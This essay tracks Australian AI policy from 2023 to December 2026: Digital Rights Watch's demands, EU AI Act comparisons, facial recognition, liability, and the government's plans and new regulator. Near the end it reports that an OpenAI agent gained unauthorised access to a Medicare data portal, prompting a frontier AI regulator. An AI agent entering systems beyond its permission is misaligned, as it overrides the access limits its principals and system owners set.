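The industry association's "blacklist" is in some ways closer to the Act. It lists exploitation and manipulation, social scoring that denies people services, predictive policing based solely on profiling, and emotion recognition used to punish workers or students. All four correspond to practices that the EU bans, though the association defined some more narrowly. It was also unclear whether the association wanted these uses banned or only restricted, since it called them examples of "high-risk use cases" and elsewhere wrote of uses to prohibit or restrict. Even so, there was some common ground for a short list of bans.

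### Facial recognition in a shopping centre

Police would be using one-to-many facial recognition if they installed cameras in a shopping centre and used software to compare every passing face with a list of wanted people. Unlocking a phone is one-to-one recognition, because the software checks a face against a single stored identity.

Under the proposals paper, the police would probably have classed the system as high-risk, since a match could lead to an arrest. The developer would have tested its accuracy for different social groups. The police would have trained people to check the matches, kept records and handled complaints. They could then have switched the cameras on, unless the government had added a separate ban. The department left open whether to adapt the duties to the needs of law enforcement.

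The EU Act starts with a ban and allows three exceptions, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* and in the condensed version published by INNOQ. Police may use such a system where strictly necessary:

- to search for particular victims of abduction or trafficking, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
- to find a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

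National law must also permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. Digital Rights Watch proposed a ban with no exceptions and did not limit it to the police.

| Purpose of the cameras | Proposals paper | EU AI Act | Digital Rights Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police search for an abducted child | Allowed with guardrails | Allowed if necessary and authorised | Banned |
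| Police search for anyone wanted for shoplifting | Allowed with guardrails | Banned | Banned |
| The centre's owner searches for known shoplifters | Allowed, with guardrails if high-risk | Outside this ban; high-risk duties and data protection law are relevant | Banned |

The argument for a ban applies even to an accurate system. Testing can reduce the number of innocent people whom police stop after a false match, but a more accurate system is also better at recording where everyone goes, so the guardrails would do little about the objection to mass surveillance. The hardest case for the charity is the search for an abducted child, and it did not explain why the EU's exceptions were too generous. One possible answer is that police need to install the cameras and software before any child disappears, and may then find other uses for them.

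The Australian Human Rights Commission took an intermediate position. It wanted a moratorium on facial recognition in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects until Parliament passed a specific law. Digital Rights Watch had cited this proposal in 2023, along with bans in San Francisco and Maine and an Illinois law that lets people sue companies for misusing their biometric data.

### A right to sue

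Digital Rights Watch wanted people harmed by AI to have "a meaningful path to redress", and expected companies to take more care if victims could sue. In October 2024 it asked the government to consider what it described as an EU proposal for a new tort, a civil wrong for which people can claim compensation even without a contract. This description was not quite right, because the proposed AI Liability Directive would have made existing kinds of claim easier to prove.

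People can rarely see how an AI system works. In its November submission on consumer law, the charity said that people know something is wrong when a toaster doesn't toast, but they can hardly assess an AI product. It therefore recommended a "presumption of causality" based on the directive.

Suppose a developer fails to run required tests on a medical chatbot, and the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. Normally the patient would have to prove that the missing tests led to the bad advice, which might require access to the model and an expert to examine it. Under the directive, a court could have presumed that link if the patient proved that the developer had failed to run the tests and that the advice had caused injury, and if the failure had probably influenced the advice. The developer could still have tried to disprove the link.

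The Australian Information Industry Association opposed a similar presumption in the EU's product liability reform. It feared more lawsuits and less innovation, and cited an American business group's view that such rules in effect reverse the burden of proof for complex products. The concern is reasonable, because a developer may be no more able than a patient to explain a particular answer. But one side has to bear the cost of that uncertainty, and there is a good argument for placing more of it on the developer, who chose to sell the system and can test it, keep records and buy insurance.

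The November submission went beyond lawsuits and proposed protections for buyers of low- and medium-risk products, which the guardrails would mostly not have covered. The charity proposed a new legal category of "digital goods" for products such as robot vacuum cleaners, which are both goods and services because the manufacturer keeps changing their software. These products would have to receive at least three years of software and security updates. The charity also wanted product safety law to cover psychological injury, such as harm from a chatbot that encourages a user to hurt themselves.

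The EU has since abandoned the directive. The European Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The EU's revised product liability rules, adopted in October 2024, still contain presumptions that help claimants. The rules cover injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, so they would not help someone whose only loss was a job she missed because of a biased CV scanner.

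### The EU model since 2024

The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, but the EU has postponed most duties for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed these amendments in November 2025, and they took effect in July 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for uses such as recruitment and policing now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products follow in August 2028. The 2024 arguments about what these duties would cost or achieve therefore remain largely untested.

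The amendments also added two bans, one on sexual deepfakes made without consent and one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The Australian Human Rights Commission had proposed treating sexual deepfakes as an unacceptable risk two years earlier.

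Critics disagree about what is wrong with the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that it demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only postponed the problem. Rights groups think it protects people too little. An article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog discusses how hard it is to separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers. The boundary matters for facial recognition because the ban does not apply to a system used exclusively for national security.

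The digital rights group Access Now also objected, in its *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024), that the EU AI Act's definition of AI depends too much on technique and overlooks risks to rights. Researchers can convert some neural networks into sets of rules that behave in much the same way, so a developer might escape the Act without making a system any safer. Access Now wanted regulators to presume that the Act covers all algorithmic and predictive systems.

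Digital Rights Watch made a similar request in October 2024, when it asked the department to include simpler automated decision-making in its definition of AI. Robodebt gave Australia a strong reason to do so. From 2016 the government used this automated scheme to claim money back from welfare recipients. The scheme relied on averaged income data and issued more than 700,000 debt notices, about 470,000 of which were wrong. It needed no machine learning, so a law that copied the EU's definition might well not have covered it.

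The Center for Data Innovation instead argued that Robodebt was caused by bad policy, poor supervision and a lack of legal checks, and that rules aimed at AI could create a false sense of security. This is a good objection to a narrow AI law, but a weaker one to the broader law that Digital Rights Watch wanted. Human oversight, records and a working complaints process might have exposed the errors sooner. But the government ran the scheme, so a regulator would have needed the power and independence to make another part of government comply.

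## Public statements of 2025 and 2026 and what the government did

In her article of 10 October 2026, O'Shea argued that digital technology and democracy are in greater tension than at any time in two centuries. She wrote that governments use surveillance to manage the upheaval that new technology causes, and that the technology concentrates power in states and companies.

She drew this lesson partly from the Thames police of the eighteenth century. Patrick Colquhoun, a statistician who helped set them up, thought that walls and locks did little to prevent crime and that people responded to "the strong and overawing hand of power". O'Shea argued that police still see safety as keeping social order rather than reducing harm, and that the public should not let security agencies define safety. The Thames police are an example of merchants and a government building surveillance together, but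 a single example cannot establish how often this happens.

Her recent Australian examples are stronger evidence. The government sought to turn commercial data systems into tools of state surveillance through the metadata retention law and the Assistance and Access Act, which targets encryption. By some counts, the security laws of the past two decades cover more than 875 offences, and at the peak parliament passed a new security law every six weeks. In July the independent monitor of these laws warned of overreach and a chilling effect on political speech and the press. A month later the government proposed making permanent several controversial powers of ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency.

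O'Shea called technology companies "overwhelmingly compliant". They may be, but companies have little choice about obeying a data retention law, so their compliance doesn't show that they share the government's aims.

She also thought the laws that governments fail to pass are revealing. She said privacy reform had "mostly withered on the vine" for five years, though she welcomed a recent change. Her argument about policing and security gives a reason for any AI law to bind the state as well as companies, since she thinks both gain from the same data. It includes no proposal for an AI act or regulator.

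Her colleagues dealt with AI law more directly. In *The Fight for Digital Rights in the Age of AI*, an article on the charity's website, Gledhill-Tucker (2025) called for broad risk-based legislation like the EU's and for changes to education, workplace and consumer law. The article repeats the five bans proposed in October 2024.

Gledhill-Tucker's main addition was that the trouble often starts when an organisation collects data, whereas many AI policies deal with the later point where a system affects someone. In Robodebt, the government used information that people had supplied for their tax returns to judge their welfare payments. Gledhill-Tucker wanted limits on such reuse and a requirement that companies delete data they no longer use for its original purpose.

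### The National AI Plan

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. According to the news report *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation*, the government had rejected the stand-alone AI act that Husic, by then a former minister, had pushed for. His successor, Tim Ayres, said the plan focused on capturing AI's economic opportunities, sharing the benefits and keeping people safe.

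The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave the reasons in *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on risk. It described existing laws as strong and "largely technology-neutral", meaning they apply to what an organisation does, whatever tool it uses. For example, an employer who rejects applicants because they are women breaks discrimination law whether a manager or a computer program makes the choice. The department also thought this approach was flexible and would use the expertise of existing regulators.

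Industry groups had made a similar case since 2023, when they told the government they preferred strengthening existing laws to adding new ones. The government could also point to a recent review of consumer law. According to Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), people who buy AI products have the same protections as people who buy anything else, and the law needed only a few minor changes. Digital Rights Watch had asked for much more in its submission to that review.

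The argument from neutral laws is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't address the case for the guardrails. Discrimination law helps a rejected job applicant who suspects that software treated her unfairly and can prove it, whereas the guardrails would have made the developer test the software before any employer used it. The department had warned in 2024 that in many sectors the law cannot impose duties before a product goes on sale. In its chapter on risk, it did not mention the guardrails or explain why that gap no longer mattered.

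The main new institution was an AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models, study the harms people experience, and advise ministers and regulators. The department did not describe any power for the institute to fine companies or keep products off the market. Existing regulators would tell the institute about gaps in the law, and the government promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed.

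In its *Media Release* (2025), issued the same day, Digital Rights Watch credited the plan with more power for regulators, continued ambition for privacy reform and a commitment to involve workers when employers adopt AI. It called these "future aspirations rather than concrete commitments" and repeated its call for separate AI legislation. It listed harms that it thought already justified a law, such as biased systems in healthcare and chatbots that promote suicide. It also criticised the plan for promoting data centres without considering their water use.

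Tom Sulston, the charity's head of policy, said that risk management plans, testing and transparency were "basic demands of any technology company". This is more favourable than the charity's view of the guardrails in 2024, but the two positions are compatible, since a weak rule may still be better than none.

Sulston also said the plan had "sold us, and our data, out to the AI companies". That is too strong, because the government had ruled out a text and data mining exception to copyright, which would have let developers copy creative works for training without permission. His complaint is stronger on personal information, because most of the privacy reforms were still missing.

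### The turn towards legislation in July 2026

The government still defended its reliance on existing law in the first half of 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026), tabled on 1 April in reply to a Senate committee, compared AI to electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology. The comparison also supports the case for AI-specific rules, because electricity has its own safety rules and regulators as well as the general law.

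Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, took a similar position in July. *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, reports that Charlton said every relevant agency would pursue AI safety under existing laws, with new powers and tougher enforcement where needed.

Days later, on 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a speech at the University of Sydney titled *AI in Australia's interests*. He promised a set of Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory", and aimed to bring a bill to parliament early in 2027, after seeking agreement from the states and territories.

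Most of the detail concerned buildings and copyright. The operators of large new data centres would have to:

- underwrite new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid;
- put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out;
- minimise their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure.

Albanese also promised that artists would control whether companies could train AI on their work, and at what price. In a media release with the same title, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton described the standards as a framework for "large data centres and AI training" and mentioned safety only briefly among the requirements. The water rules partly addressed the charity's complaint of the previous December, but the announcement did not require employers to check whether their hiring software discriminates.

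Albanese used Australia's social media age limit to argue for acting early. He asked his audience to imagine if the world had limited social media ten years ago, when people first understood its risks. Digital Rights Watch makes much the same argument for regulating AI before it does more harm. But Albanese did not want to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk", because he thought this could drive investment away.

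He also argued that Australia could set terms because AI companies need its land and energy. This gives the government leverage over a company that wants to build a data centre in Australia, but much less over one that sells Australian employers software run on servers abroad. Many of the harms described in the charity's submissions could come from such software.

The government set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department on the day of the speech. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, the office coordinates work on the new standards and is also meant to "unlock AI training in Australia". It is not a regulator. Giving one office both tasks may speed up the bill but could also make the office reluctant to propose rules that investors dislike.

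### The consumer safety priorities

The announcement on everyday harms came separately, on 20 July. Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, set out five areas of work:

- a "digital duty of care", which would make AI companies build in safety and deal with potential harm in advance;
- consultation on a second round of privacy reform;
- workplace safety, through a forum on AI and employment;
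- options in consumer law for problems such as surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses data about customers to set what each one pays;
- a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies.

The duty of care is closest to what Digital Rights Watch had been asking for, because it would apply before anyone is hurt. It is also the only item the ministers expressly promised to legislate. For the others, they promised to consult, examine options or develop a framework.

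The framework for federal agencies addresses the kind of failure that occurred in Robodebt. It matters more because the government said in the National AI Plan that it was developing AI to detect fraud. The framework would not cover banks or private employers that make decisions with software, although the charity had wanted people to be able to appeal those decisions too.

In *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, Fraser (2026) welcomed the new energy but reasonably asked whether the plan was coherent. A single hiring tool could raise issues under workplace rules, privacy law and discrimination law, each handled by a different minister or regulator. An AI act could have given the tool's developer one set of duties, though the overlaps would have remained.

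Sulston spoke for the charity in Green Left's *Digital Rights Watch on Albanese and AI* (2026), a radio discussion on 24 July about whether the government was doing enough. On 20 August parliament appointed a joint committee on AI to review whether existing laws are adequate in areas including copyright, national security, consumer protection and deepfakes. *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, concluded that purpose-built AI regulation was "back on the horizon".

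### The Medicare breach and the AI safety regulator

In June, an OpenAI agent had already gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal linked to Australia's public healthcare system. The breach would change the government's plans. After OpenAI reported it, the government ordered a rapid review in September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) reported that the breach had also prompted cybersecurity investigations.

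On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator. Digital Rights Watch had asked for such a regulator two years earlier, but Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) describes it as a response to the breach, so it would be wrong to credit the charity.

The regulator would oversee "frontier" AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), they would have to let independent evaluators examine their models, keep security controls in place through development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents. The regulator could impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their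 safety and security frameworks. The duties would be part of the planned Australian AI Standards legislation, according to Dundas Lawyers' *Artificial intelligence law*.

The government also published the review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. The reviewers also raised the possibility of criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. Accepting the reporting recommendation committed the government only to considering a requirement, but Albanese had separately said that companies would have to report incidents.

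Prompt reports from companies would solve only part of the problem, because the public might still hear nothing for weeks after officials were notified. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra as well.

The November plan is stricter than the guardrails in one respect. It would require frontier companies to accept independent evaluation, whereas in 2024 the department left open whether developers could assess their own compliance. The plan also addresses, at least in outline, the charity's complaint that the guardrails came without specific penalties.

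But it covers far fewer organisations than the guardrails would have. A small firm that sells CV scanners is probably not a frontier company, and neither is an employer that buys one. The announced duties also leave out several guardrails that would have helped the applicant directly, such as the requirements to tell her about the software and let her challenge the result.

This is nearly the reverse of what Digital Rights Watch wanted in 2023, when it put documented harms ahead of speculative ones. The new duties are closer to what another group sought in 2024 out of concern about catastrophic risk. But an AI agent had entered a government system without permission, which by Digital Rights Watch's own standard is a present harm rather than a speculative one.

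### The demands and the record

The table lists the main demands of the 2023 and 2024 submissions and the status of each in early December 2026. "Proposed" means the government has announced a measure but parliament has not passed it.

| Demand | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specific law | A bill planned for early 2027 would cover large data centres, AI training and frontier companies | Proposed |
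| Bans | The announced measures include none of the charity's five bans; separately, sharing sexual deepfakes without consent is a crime, and the government is working to ban "nudify" apps | Absent |
| Regulator | A new body would oversee frontier companies; existing regulators would deal with other uses | Proposed |
| Penalties | The new regulator could penalise frontier companies | Proposed |
| Privacy reform | Some changes have become law, and the government has promised consultation on a second round | Partly met |
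| Human rights act | It is not among the AI safety priorities of July 2026 | Absent |
| Right to sue | People can sue over serious invasions of privacy; the government has announced no general right to compensation for harm from AI | Partly met |

The missing bans matter most for facial recognition. In the shopping centre example, the November duties might apply to a frontier company that supplied the model, but other laws, including privacy law, would determine whether the police may switch the cameras on.

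One of the privacy changes takes effect on 10 December 2026. From that date, according to the OAIC, organisations' privacy policies must mention automated decisions that use personal information and may significantly affect someone's rights or interests. This requirement provides none of the three rights that Digital Rights Watch asked for in 2023, such as the right to have a decision reviewed. A rejected job applicant could still learn from the policy that the employer used software, and she could hardly complain about it without knowing that.

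The right to sue is similarly narrow. White & Case's *IP IT year in review infographic* (2025) notes that the new tort for serious invasions of privacy has commenced. It could help someone whose intimate information a company has misused, but probably not someone who lost a job or a loan because of a biased score, if the company had obtained the data lawfully and kept it private. The OAIC has no direct role in these cases, although the commissioner can take part if the court agrees, so claimants must largely bring and pay for their own.
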